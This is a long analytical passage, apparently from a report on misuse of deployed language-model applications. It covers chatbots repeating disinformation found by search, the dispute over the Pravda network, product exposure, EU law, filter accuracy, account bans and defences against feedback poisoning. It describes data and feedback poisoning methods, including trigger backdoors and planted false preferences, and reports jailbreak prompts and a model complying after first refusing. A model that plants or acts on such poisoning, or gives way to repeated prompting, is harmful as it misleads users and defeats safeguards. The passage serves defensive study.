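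A month later, a false video about an American politician spread through retrieval. It appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas. In it, a man claiming to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, falsely accused him of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was probably AI-generated, and more than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) identified the video as fake on 21 October and reported that the real person whose name it used denied being the man on screen.

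Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked several assistants whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Microsoft's Copilot and two Google products, Gemini and AI Overview, repeated the lie, though the pages that AI Overview cited didn't mention it. A good answer would have attributed the accusation to an unverified or fake video.

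The Council on Foreign Relations says the models "absorbed" the story, but a company is unlikely to have retrained them on it within a day. The models much more likely found it by searching, when few reliable pages about it existed. The Council also considers it unclear whether Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots or simply benefited from them. Nobody has published how many voters asked an assistant about the story, so chatbots may have added a great deal to the video's audience or almost nothing.

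Web pages can also affect a model's weights if a provider includes them in pre-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch and replaced 0.1% of the training text with poisoned documents. In one attack, the documents were made-up chats in which an assistant always preferred one product to another, such as HP printers to Epson, or got a fact wrong, such as which of two rivers is longer. The effects of three of the four attacks, including this one, persisted after supervised fine-tuning and DPO on clean data. The exception was an attempt to make the model obey harmful requests.

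The other attacks needed a secret trigger, but the false preferences appeared for any user who asked about the subject. Zhang and his co-authors measured them by checking which of two prepared answers had the higher probability under the model, so, as with the votes on invented animals, the model might state the falsehood less often in ordinary conversation than the measurements suggest. To poison 0.1% of the training data for a model trained on a trillion tokens, the attacker would have to plant a billion tokens. Souly and colleagues later needed only 250 documents to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, but that is simpler to teach than a false belief.

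A falsehood in the weights is the hardest to remove because there is no page or memory entry to delete, but it isn't necessarily the most harmful. A fake page that reaches voters the day before an election may do more damage than a bias in the weights that no user's question ever triggers.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known claim of large-scale chatbot poisoning concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a NewsGuard report from March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In their tests, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

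Sadeghi and Blachez argue that the Pravda network does this deliberately and writes more for AI models than for human readers, a tactic that others call LLM grooming. As evidence of intent, they quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference there that pushing Russian narratives "can actually change worldwide AI". The remark shows that at least one propagandist had the idea, but not why the network publishes so much.

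Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Misinformation Review, 2025). On one day in April 2025, they asked four chatbots each of 13 questions four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

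Alyukov and colleagues attribute these cases to data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover. Three of the 13 questions concerned well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had debunked, and none of these led to a Pravda citation. All 34 citations came from questions about narrow claims whose details appeared mainly in Pravda stories. The researchers reason that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of question.

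They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as false. Differences like these can easily produce a large gap. The Insider reports that in a separate study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to manipulative ones.

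The Harvard study also has a weakness, because each question accounts for 32 of the 416 answers. Replacing one question could therefore shift the overall rate by as much as eight percentage points, more than the 5% the study reports. Alyukov and colleagues call the study preliminary.

Later audits are much larger, and they mostly support the lower figure for ordinary use. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models to 6,000 questions about Ukraine. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, and the rate was lower still for questions based on normal news. NewsGuard's own later work, a joint experiment with NPR, also supports the lower figure. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) reports that six chatbots debunked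 false claims from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than both.

Data voids, subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, seem to matter. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates the risk of disinformation on websites, deliberately chose such subjects for its test. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Many of these answers attributed the claim to Russia or added a warning, but Claude presented it as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in 34%. Asked eight times whether Russia had captured a particular Ukrainian village, Mistral sometimes confirmed it outright and sometimes found no evidence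 for it.

But data voids can't explain every citation of a hostile source. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. Sources that hostile states own or influence were cited in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, compared with 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, where a reliable alternative should have been available. The answers were generally factual despite these citations. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the citations to hostile sources, and most of the rest were to Russian state media and institutions operating under their own names.

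The two explanations are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. Data voids explain how a false claim reaches an answer, but not why someone published it. A propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would sensibly pick subjects that nobody else covers, which would produce the same pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found. They acknowledge that someone may create a void on purpose. Their results are therefore good evidence that the Pravda network has had little influence on answers to common questions, but weak evidence about what its owners intended.

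Excluding hostile websites from search may not be enough to fix the problem. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it they appeared for only one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of 34, perhaps because other sites had copied the claim. More reliable coverage may work better. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often where there are many questionable sources and few good ones.

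### Is the distinction overdrawn?

A lie that someone generates once and posts online can outlast every current chatbot, and people can keep reading it for years. The Talarico video had 850,000 views in a day, while the successful attack in the invented example caused 30,000 bad answers in a month. Companies replace their models every few months, and a new version may not have the old one's bias. If poisoning is worse because of its persistence and reach, then much published disinformation is worse than most poisoning.

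This objection is right about duration and audience. "One-off" describes the effect on the model and is a poor guide to the total harm. Grok's images, for example, harmed the women and children they depicted. A provider would be wrong to rank every poisoned vote above every abusive session.

The stronger reason to treat poisoning separately is that outsiders can do less about it. Everyone who watched the Talarico video saw the same footage, so X could suspend the account, and fact-checkers could examine the footage and ask the real person about it. A poisoned chatbot gives its bad answers in private and words each one differently. A user who gets one may never learn that thousands of others did too, and neither journalists nor rival companies can inspect the votes behind it. Outsiders can report bad answers, and several companies changed or removed answers NPR showed them, but fixing answers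 one at a time doesn't remove the cause.

People may also trust an answer they asked for more than a post they scrolled past. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that chatbots gave the Talarico story "the authority of an answer rather than a post". This is plausible, but the Council offers no measurements, and people who already distrust chatbots might trust the answer less than the post.

Text produced by one-off misuse can also poison other systems later. A propagandist may use a chatbot once to write a fake article without changing the chatbot's model. If another company's assistant then finds the article in a search, or that company trains its next model on it, the article starts to influence the answers other people get. Blocking the propagandist's account at that point would not remove the article, and the company whose chatbot wrote it may have no control over the assistant that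 repeats it.

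## Which applications are most exposed to which abuse?

How much abuse an application attracts, and how much harm follows, depends largely on its design, so two applications built on the same model can face different problems. A bot that posts on a social network mainly attracts attempts to provoke offensive output, a programming interface is mainly useful to people producing spam or disinformation, and a coding assistant that learns from its users is vulnerable to poisoned feedback. No company appears to have published abuse rates for such different products, so this comparison is based on reasoning and known cases.

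### The design features that matter

In its guidance for developers using Gemini, Google compares a haiku generator with an application that helps law firms draft contracts. A bad haiku does less harm than a bad contract, but a wider range of people will use the haiku generator, so more of them may try to break it. Total harm depends on the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the damage each success does, and a design feature can affect any of these.

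Applications with free-form input and output are the most exposed to abuse. If customers pick a question from a menu and the application shows an article that staff wrote, customers can't make it swear, but it also can't help with a problem the staff didn't foresee.

Applications whose output is public attract more attempts to provoke offensive output, and that output does more damage. People who provoke a public bot get an audience immediately, whereas with a private one they have to share a screenshot. Anyone a public bot insults may also see the insult.

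It is hard to keep abusers out of an application that allows anonymous use, because a site that knows only someone's internet address can't easily stop that person from coming back. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) did not require participants to create an account. Seven jailbreak prompts, many of them exact copies of text circulating online, appeared 9,845 times in its data. They came from at most 1,297 of about 205,000 internet addresses, an average of at least 7.5 per address.

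Limits on volume work best when users also have to identify themselves. Suppose a writing tool allows each account 50 texts a day. AkiraBot's operator, who targeted 420,000 websites, would need 280 accounts to write one text per website in a month. That is easy if accounts are free and much harder if each one needs a payment card, a requirement that OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends to reduce risk. The French agency that published 8,913 fake news articles would need only six accounts to produce them in a month. Such a limit therefore obstructs bulk spam far more than it obstructs propaganda.

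The type of output matters more than its length, because fake comments and advertisements are short. A cloned voice or an edited photograph can harm a real person in ways that a paragraph usually can't, and insecure code can put the customers of whoever runs it at risk.

The same output is more harmful when the audience is vulnerable, though a vulnerable audience doesn't make a model easier to provoke. For example, a murderous villain may amuse an adult but frighten a seven-year-old.

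An application with access to tools or accounts can act on what it writes. The spammer behind AkiraBot had to build software to fill in contact forms. A writing tool that sends email from its own domain would deliver a spammer's messages itself, and spam filters might let them through because honest customers use the same domain.

Feedback poisoning is possible only if users' ratings, corrections or conversations reach training.

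### Five products compared

| Product | Why it is exposed | Abuse that matters most | Most useful single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's support chatbot | Anyone can open it, and it can write almost anything | Offensive triggering | Show only answers that staff have checked |
| Bot on a social network | It publishes at once, under its own name, to strangers | Offensive triggering | Reply privately and let users do the posting |
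| General writing tool or programming interface | It produces free-form text in bulk for use elsewhere | Spam and disinformation | Limit the volume for each identified customer |
| Coding assistant that learns from accepted suggestions | Each acceptance may enter training | Feedback poisoning | Train only on feedback from known users |
| Companion or game character | Role-play is the purpose, and children may take part | Offensive triggering | Reserve open-ended role-play for verified adults |

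A shop's support chatbot is of little use to a spammer, who can buy the same text from a provider for a fraction of a cent. Its ratings are a danger only if the shop trains on them. Most abusers will want an embarrassing answer, and they will try to get one even from a chatbot with a dull purpose. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) studied CarbonBot, which tried to sell people carbon offsets for their flights through Facebook Messenger. Gender studies students labelled its users' messages, and 6.7% of their labels were "abusive". The abuse was mostly insults directed at the chatbot, which is different from provoking offensive output, but it shows that people misbehave even with a sales assistant.

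A chatbot that shows only checked answers could not have written the poem that DPD's chatbot wrote, but it needs a way to transfer users to a human.

The main problem with a bot on a social network is automatic publication. AI21 Labs, which sells access to its own models, therefore told developers in *Responsible use* not to let a model post automatically on any public site where more than 100 people might see the result. Developers could build a bot for a seven-person workplace channel, but a person had to check every tweet from a Twitter bot.

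A person can check ten posts a day, but nobody could have checked all of Grok's replies. At that volume, making replies private is more practical than checking them. Users could still publish the replies, but under their own names, which many would hesitate to do. Private replies would do much less for the people in pictures that users had Grok edit to undress them, because making such a picture already wrongs them. To protect them, the developer has to block the edit itself.

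People use a general writing tool or a programming interface (which lets software send prompts directly to a model) to produce text that will be used elsewhere. Offensive output matters less here because the customer normally sees it before anyone else does. Feedback poisoning is also unlikely if the provider keeps customers' text out of training, as OpenAI promised businesses in its *Business terms* (2023). Volume limits can hinder honest customers, such as a shop that needs 5,000 product descriptions, so a provider would have to raise the limit for customers it has checked. In 2022 OpenAI reported that such limits unexpectedly helped customers control their spending.

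An attacker can give false feedback to a coding assistant that learns from accepted suggestions just by accepting bad code. The company could train only on feedback from people it knows. GitHub did something similar for about a year, using data from Microsoft employees before it turned to the public, and it reports that programmers then accepted more suggestions in several programming languages. But employees' feedback may not cover the obscure software libraries where a few dishonest acceptances could do the most damage.

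According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor is also exploring versions of its model for individual organisations. One dishonest employee would have more influence on such a version than on the shared model, though the employer would know everyone who could have given feedback.

A companion or game character is hard to protect because its users want it to play a part. Much of what they ask for is sexual. Of the user messages that OpenAI's filter flagged in *WildChat*, it classed 88.5% as sexual. Cercas Curry and colleagues found significantly more sexual harassment of Alana, a social chatbot with a female name and voice, than of CarbonBot, which had no gender, or ELIZA, a text-only imitation therapist. The three systems differed in many other ways, so the female name and voice may not be the reason.

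The developer of a companion app may intend it to engage in sexual role-play with adults, but the same conversation with a child is a serious failure, so checking users' ages would help more than a stricter filter for everyone. Age checks reduce users' privacy somewhat, and children can get round many of them. In a game that children play, such as Fortnite, the alternative is to limit characters to lines that writers have approved, but players then lose the improvisation they came for.

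### Do measured abuse rates differ between products?

The closest thing to a comparison covers five general chatbots. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had shared through public links and ran two toxicity detectors on them, the free program Detoxify and OpenAI's filter.

| Chatbot | Users' messages flagged by Detoxify | Users' messages flagged by OpenAI's filter | Chatbot's replies flagged by OpenAI's filter |
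|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.1% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 2.8% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 5.2% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini | 4.3% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 5.6% | 2.7% | 3.1% |

The ranking of applications depends on the detector. Claude's users have the highest rate according to Detoxify but the second lowest according to OpenAI's filter, and only 946 of the conversations were with Claude. Perplexity, a search tool, has the lowest rate in every column. 63% of its users' requests were for information, compared with 34% of ChatGPT's. This fits the idea that a narrower purpose attracts less abuse, but Perplexity is only one product.

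Within each chatbot, users who sent more toxic messages tended to get more toxic replies, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. The chatbots may have copied their users' tone. A shared subject could also produce this pattern, since a filter will flag both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies in an erotic story.

People choose which conversations to share, and they may prefer funny or shocking ones or hide anything embarrassing. How researchers collect conversations can matter much more than the differences between chatbots. OpenAI's filter flagged 2.9% of users' messages in *ShareChat*, but when Zhao and colleagues tested ShareGPT, an older collection of shared conversations, the filter flagged only 0.16%. The filter may also have changed between the two studies.

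None of this evidence compares help desks with games or coding assistants, and toxicity detectors don't check for spam, propaganda or dishonest votes. A provider could compare products better by using its own records to count confirmed cases of abuse per million requests for each type.

### From approving applications to monitoring them

OpenAI once reviewed every application built on GPT-3 for its exposure to abuse before developers could release it, according to *Understanding use case guidelines*, part of a Packt handbook for developers written at the time. OpenAI's rules reflected several of the features above. *Addressing potential approval issues*, from the same handbook, describes an application that answered questions only from a file its developer supplied, and places it in the class that OpenAI "almost always" approved.

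OpenAI was stricter with free-form and public products. In February 2021 it clarified that developers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. Under its *Sharing & Publication Policy*, developers needed approval before they started work on any social-media application. According to *Is it allowed if I use the API*, a thread on its developer forum, OpenAI also turned down open-ended chatbots because people might become attached to them, misuse them or seek medical and legal advice from them.

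*Best practices for deploying language models*, published by OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs in June 2022, still listed approval of applications among the ways to enforce rules. By late October, according to its registration form, OpenAI let developers launch without waiting for an answer if they sent an ID for each end user. On 9 November it stopped requiring registration and said it would monitor for violations both automatically and manually. Three weeks later it released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot of a kind it had previously not allowed other developers to build.

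OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. They cover all its products and forbid conduct such as spam, harassment, impersonation and political campaigning in any application. But OpenAI has reintroduced approval requirements in a few cases. A platform that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models now needs permission, while a developer who only builds a feature on a model does not. Law enforcement uses also need approval, as national security uses already did under the *Usage policies* (2025). The new policies also describe case-by-case exceptions for particular partners.

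The old review system had limits. By the time OpenAI ended its waiting list, tens of thousands of developers were using its models, and a reviewer could judge only what each developer disclosed. AkiraBot's operator would presumably have described a marketing tool. Monitoring didn't stop AkiraBot quickly either. Its spam went unnoticed for four months, according to OODAloop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters*.

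However, a review can reveal things that monitoring prompts and answers often can't, such as whether the text will appear in a private window or on a public page, and whether a child will read it. Developers know these things from the start, so a short form about audience and publication would give a provider some of this information without making anyone wait for approval.

### What OpenAI and Google advise developers now

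Both companies now leave most of these choices to developers, and their advice is similar. Google says narrower tasks often carry less risk, and suggests an application that expands a user's outline of an email instead of writing the whole reply. It also suggests letting users choose from a list of prompts the developer has tested. OpenAI likewise suggests having users choose from a menu, such as a list of films taken from Wikipedia, and says sending a customer to the best existing support article can be safer than writing a new answer.

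Google and OpenAI give different advice on deliberate misuse. Google recommends giving each user an ID and limiting how many requests they can send in a given period. OpenAI puts more emphasis on identifying users. It advises developers to require a login and to send OpenAI a scrambled identifier for each user, so that it can trace abuse to one person without disrupting the developer's other customers. The identifiers are optional now, but in late 2022 developers had to send them if they wanted to launch before OpenAI had finished its review.

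OpenAI still advises developers to limit output length to reduce misuse, although its pilot study found that such limits had little effect on violations. A limit may help a particular product, such as a tool that writes 20-word captions and never needs to return an essay.

Google recommends collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and notes that feedback can help developers choose better examples for their prompts. It doesn't warn that people may rate dishonestly. If a developer automatically copied the best-rated answers into the system prompt, a few false votes could affect every user much sooner than poisoned training data would, because the model wouldn't need any training. A bad example would be easy to remove from the prompt if someone noticed it.

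### "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" in EU law

European law expects some companies to plan for abuse. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. *Recital 65*, an explanatory passage, uses the phrase "readily predictable human behaviour". After the incidents with Tay, DPD and Fortnite, a company could hardly argue that it had no way to predict that users would try to make a chatbot swear.

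In its *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), the law firm White & Case objects that the definition doesn't specify whether the intention that counts is that of the provider, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) or someone else. Article 3 resolves much of this by defining "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A shop that advertises a chatbot with "ask me anything" would therefore find it harder to call an unusual question misuse.

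Under *Article 9*, in the European Commission's text, companies must evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse only for high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants. None of the five products above is normally high-risk. The same article requires companies to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18, but this doesn't cover an ordinary companion app either. Under Recital 65, companies needn't give a system extra training to deal with foreseeable misuse, but are encouraged to consider it. The first of the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027, after a postponement described in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

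When a developer builds on another company's model, responsibility depends on what the developer does with it. The Act defines the "provider" of a system as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name, so the term can cover an application's developer as well as the company that trained the model. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's text, a developer who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, for example by turning a chatbot into a tool that screens job applicants, becomes the provider and takes on the legal duties.

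The original company must then supply technical documents, explain known limitations and failures, and give access for testing, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Companies that train general-purpose models must also give documentation to developers who build on those models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

A developer who retrains a model may become responsible for the model as well as the application. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Preference tuning on a shop's customer ratings would normally use far less, and writing a system prompt involves no training.

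## What do developers do about it, and how well does it work?

Developers can recognise most abusive messages, but they also flag many harmless ones. They find it harder to keep banned spammers away. Researchers have tested most methods for removing dishonest feedback only in small experiments or not at all.

### Refusals, filters and narrower tasks

Providers train models to refuse some requests, so every application built on them has some protection against provocation from the start. But a provider can train only for rules that suit all its customers, so a bank that wants no insults at all has to add its own rules.

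Refusals are also inconsistent. In one of the Chinese surveillance cases that Anthropic disrupted, Claude refused a request and then complied after further prompting. In another, it complied over many sessions. As in the Malaysian case, a user can try again after a refusal.

Many developers therefore add a filter, a separate program that checks the user's message, the model's answer, or both. An input filter can stop an abusive request before the developer pays for an answer. An output filter can also catch offensive text that nobody asked for, but users have to wait while it checks. OpenAI offers developers a free filter and advises them to try to break their own application, for example by pushing it off topic, and to give users a way to report problems to a person.

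A narrower task makes filtering easier. If a delivery company's chatbot answers only questions about parcels, its filter can block all poems without having to detect which ones are offensive. But it may also block a customer who describes a real problem in an unusual way.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1% of the messages sent to an application are abusive. A filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent ones. For 10,000 messages, the numbers are:

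abusive messages flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95

innocent messages flagged: 9,900 × 0.02 = 198

share of flags that are wrong: 198 / (95 + 198) = 68%

About two in three flags are wrong, even though the filter classifies 98% of all messages correctly. Innocent messages outnumber abusive ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on innocent messages produces more false flags than there are abusive messages. If 10% of messages were abusive, only 16% of the same filter's flags would be wrong.

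The harm from false flags depends on how the developer responds to a flag. If the application only declines to answer, 198 people have to rephrase a message. A developer who banned users after one flag would lose most of its regular customers, because someone who sends 100 innocent messages has an 87% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

Counting flags per account works better. If the developer acts only after three flags in 20 messages, it will wrongly act against about 0.7% of innocent users, while someone who sends ten abusive messages out of 20 is almost certain to be caught. These figures assume that false flags fall at random, but a crime writer may trigger the filter every day for the same innocent reason and so look like a persistent abuser.

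### How accurate are current filters?

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested general-purpose language models as filters on the same set of about 1,400 items from seven existing benchmarks. About half the items were harmful. Most of the models were small, and they made very different mistakes.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
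| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |

Llama missed few harmful items mainly because it flagged almost everything. Hu also tested four models built specifically for filtering. They raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harmful items of kinds their makers hadn't designed them to detect.

If 1% of an application's messages were abusive, gpt-5.4-mini's error rates would make 92% of its flags wrong. The figure would probably be lower for most products, because one of the benchmarks consists partly of innocent questions worded to provoke a needless refusal, and ordinary customers ask fewer of these.

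Developers can reduce errors by sending uncertain cases to a person. When Hu set aside the half of the items each model was least confident about, the error rate on the rest fell for every model, though by very different amounts. The models were also overconfident, so developers shouldn't take a stated confidence of 95% literally.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) shows the base-rate problem with real posts. Human annotators flagged 2.4% of a random set. Given typical examples of forbidden content, four models flagged between 21% and 28%. The highest rate was gemma3's, and even if that model caught every bad post, more than 90% of its flags would be wrong by the annotators' standard. With a different choice of examples, it flagged 55%. Gemini 3.5 did much better and stayed below 6% throughout, but if a model flagged 6% and caught every bad post, three out of five of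 its flags would still be wrong.

Companies that sell or release filters report better results for their own filters than for competitors'. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares filters with each set to flag at most 5% of safe items. The makers' own filter caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful answers, while the best competitors caught 66.1% and 65.7%. The makers chose the test, so a developer with different customers may see a smaller advantage.

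A single accuracy score can also hide how often a filter flags harmless content. According to *Exstill* (2026), a filter called Polyglot-DC2-Guard scored within one point of its strongest competitor on a measure that penalises both missed harmful content and false alarms. But it flagged 9.8% of a set of harmless content, less than half the competitor's rate. The filter's makers again did the testing. A shop choosing between two such filters would learn more by running both on a few thousand of its own customers' messages.

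### Finding spammers by their accounts

A request for spam or propaganda can look harmless on its own, as AkiraBot's messages showed. OpenAI calls such requests a grey zone and looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead. Anthropic found an extreme case in April 2026, when a Chinese company used Claude to chat with at least 25,000 real dating-app users through more than 4,700 fake personas. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation showed that the company was charging people to talk to these personas.

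Volume limits alone do little against someone who can open many accounts. The Bangladeshi operator who mass-produced fake news rotated among 29 Claude accounts. A provider therefore has to work out which accounts the same person controls.

Developers can link accounts that share a payment method, an internet address or a piece of code, or that send the same unusual instructions or make requests at the same times. They can also use outside evidence. In one phishing case, OpenAI found that someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly sent the phishing messages. Anthropic tries to trace groups of suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can ban them all together. Weak links can lead to mistakes, since everyone in a university library may share an internet address.

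Some providers also check identity. Anthropic can require users to prove who they are when it sees signs of resold access or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. Blocking a country by internet address is much weaker, because VPNs hide a user's location. The Russian operators described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. Identity checks also burden honest users, some of whom have good reasons not to hand a passport to an AI company.

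After a ban, providers often share indicators such as the operation's web domains, social media accounts and server addresses with other companies. OpenAI and Meta exchanged information on scam networks, which led to further investigations. OpenAI used Anthropic's published account of one influence operation to connect it to "A2Z", a network OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

Sharing indicators, such as domains and accounts, helps because each company sees a different part of an operation. The model provider sees the prompts, while a social network sees the fake accounts and their audience. But indicators go out of date as soon as the operator replaces those domains and accounts. Sharing can also spread a mistake if several companies ban the same innocent customer on one company's evidence.

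### What ban totals can show

Anthropic (2026) reports how many accounts it bans every six months. The table combines its latest figures with those it published in February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
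| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

These totals show that Anthropic enforces its rules on a large scale, but not that abuse grew almost eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic may have improved its detection, gained users, or faced more people who open accounts in bulk. It found nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in one pool used by the Chinese company Alibaba, so thousands of bans can involve a single organisation. The two 2025 reports mention only breaches of the usage policy, while the 2026 reports also list breaches of the terms of service and the rules on supported countries. Anthropic gives no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 11.4 million accounts sent spam.

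In early 2026 Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or 11% of those that people appealed, up from 3% in the previous period. The total number of wrongful bans was probably higher than 42,000, since some innocent users give up or go to a competitor instead of appealing. It was probably lower than 1.2 million, which is about 11% of all the bans, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal than someone who opened 500 throwaway accounts.

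### Do banned users simply go elsewhere?

A common objection to bans is that determined abusers come back under a new name, buy resold access or switch to an open-weight model, and many certainly try. After Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave researchers in blocked countries covert access to American models, the operator was back within days. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. The Kenyan propagandist in OpenAI's tip was an old offender who had returned to OpenAI's own service. OpenAI says that scam centres very often respond to a ban by starting again with small changes.

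Others use a different model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same person later used it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the organisation's own computers, so a refusal was unlikely to stop an operation of that size.

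Defenders of bans reply that abusers who have to move lose time and get worse results. This seems right for difficult work. In a case outside the three kinds of misuse covered here, Anthropic's filters blocked a researcher's dangerous work on bird flu in its stronger models, so the researcher used two older, weaker ones, which Anthropic estimated gave mainly clerical help. Resold access also carries risks for the buyer. One group that advertised cheap access to Claude secretly sent its customers' prompts to a different model and stole the Anthropic login details of anyone who signed up.

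The reply is much weaker for spam, because a short advertisement doesn't need the best model and open-weight models can write a million of them for less than $100. A banned spammer who switches to one may lose a few days and hardly any quality. Propaganda falls in between, since an article that has to persuade an editor needs better writing than a fake comment.

The effect of banning an influence operation is hard to measure. OpenAI disrupted a Russian network it called "Stop News" in October 2024, and within a year found the operators using ChatGPT again. Their main X account had only 172 followers, but the ban may not be the reason. Later research suggested that the network's reach had been exaggerated from the start, because its supposed partnerships with British websites were probably fake. OpenAI lowered its original rating of the network from Category Three to Category Two. The clearest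 change was that the operators used far fewer AI-generated images, which a French government agency also noticed after OpenAI and Meta exposed the network.

The evidence on how often abusers return after a ban is incomplete. Nobody counts those who give up, and those who return unnoticed don't appear in any report. Finding abusers on a second service also doesn't show that a ban drove them there. The people behind A2Z may have switched to Claude after OpenAI banned them, or they may have used both all along.

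Bans probably do the most damage when they remove something that takes time to rebuild. An operator can regenerate 300 articles in an afternoon but can't regain a lost audience as quickly. When WhatsApp removed a Cambodian scam centre's fake investment groups, the scammers had to tell their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. Developers may therefore hurt an operation more by sharing indicators with the platform that carries its messages than by closing its chatbot account.

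### Deciding whose feedback to trust

Against feedback poisoning, a company can still act at any time before it trains on the votes.

The simplest safeguard is to limit how many votes from each account can enter training. If an attacker needs 200 votes on one subject, and each account is limited to five votes per subject, the attacker needs 40 accounts instead of one. If the company also selects only one vote in a hundred for training, the attacker needs 4,000. Most people rate few answers, so this would discard little honest feedback. The limit would not stop someone who can buy thousands of accounts, as Gmail's spammers could.

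A company can also give more weight to ratings from users who have been reliable. To measure reliability, it might mix in some answers that paid experts have already judged and check how often each user agrees with the experts. If a vote from a new account counts a tenth as much as one from an established rater, 200 votes from new accounts have the weight of 20. This also reduces the influence of honest new customers, even if they are the only ones who have noticed a fault.

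Developers can also count a vote only when people who usually disagree with one another agree on it. Forty accounts that always vote alike would then count for little more than one. But this works poorly for obscure subjects, where a handful of votes can do the most harm. If only a few people rate answers about a small software library, the company has to either ignore their feedback or trust it.

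Nobody appears to have published a test of vote limits or required agreement as defenses against poisoned language-model feedback, so the case for them rests on this kind of reasoning. Researchers have studied user weighting more closely.

### Learning from helpers and ignoring trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, asked whether a system can tell honest users ("helpers") from dishonest ones ("trolls") without being told in advance which are which. They tested this on a simpler task than training a chatbot. Users supplied short pieces of text and labelled each one safe or unsafe, and the researchers trained a 128-million-parameter classifier on 200 of these examples, about ten per user. In most experiments half the users were trolls, who typically gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

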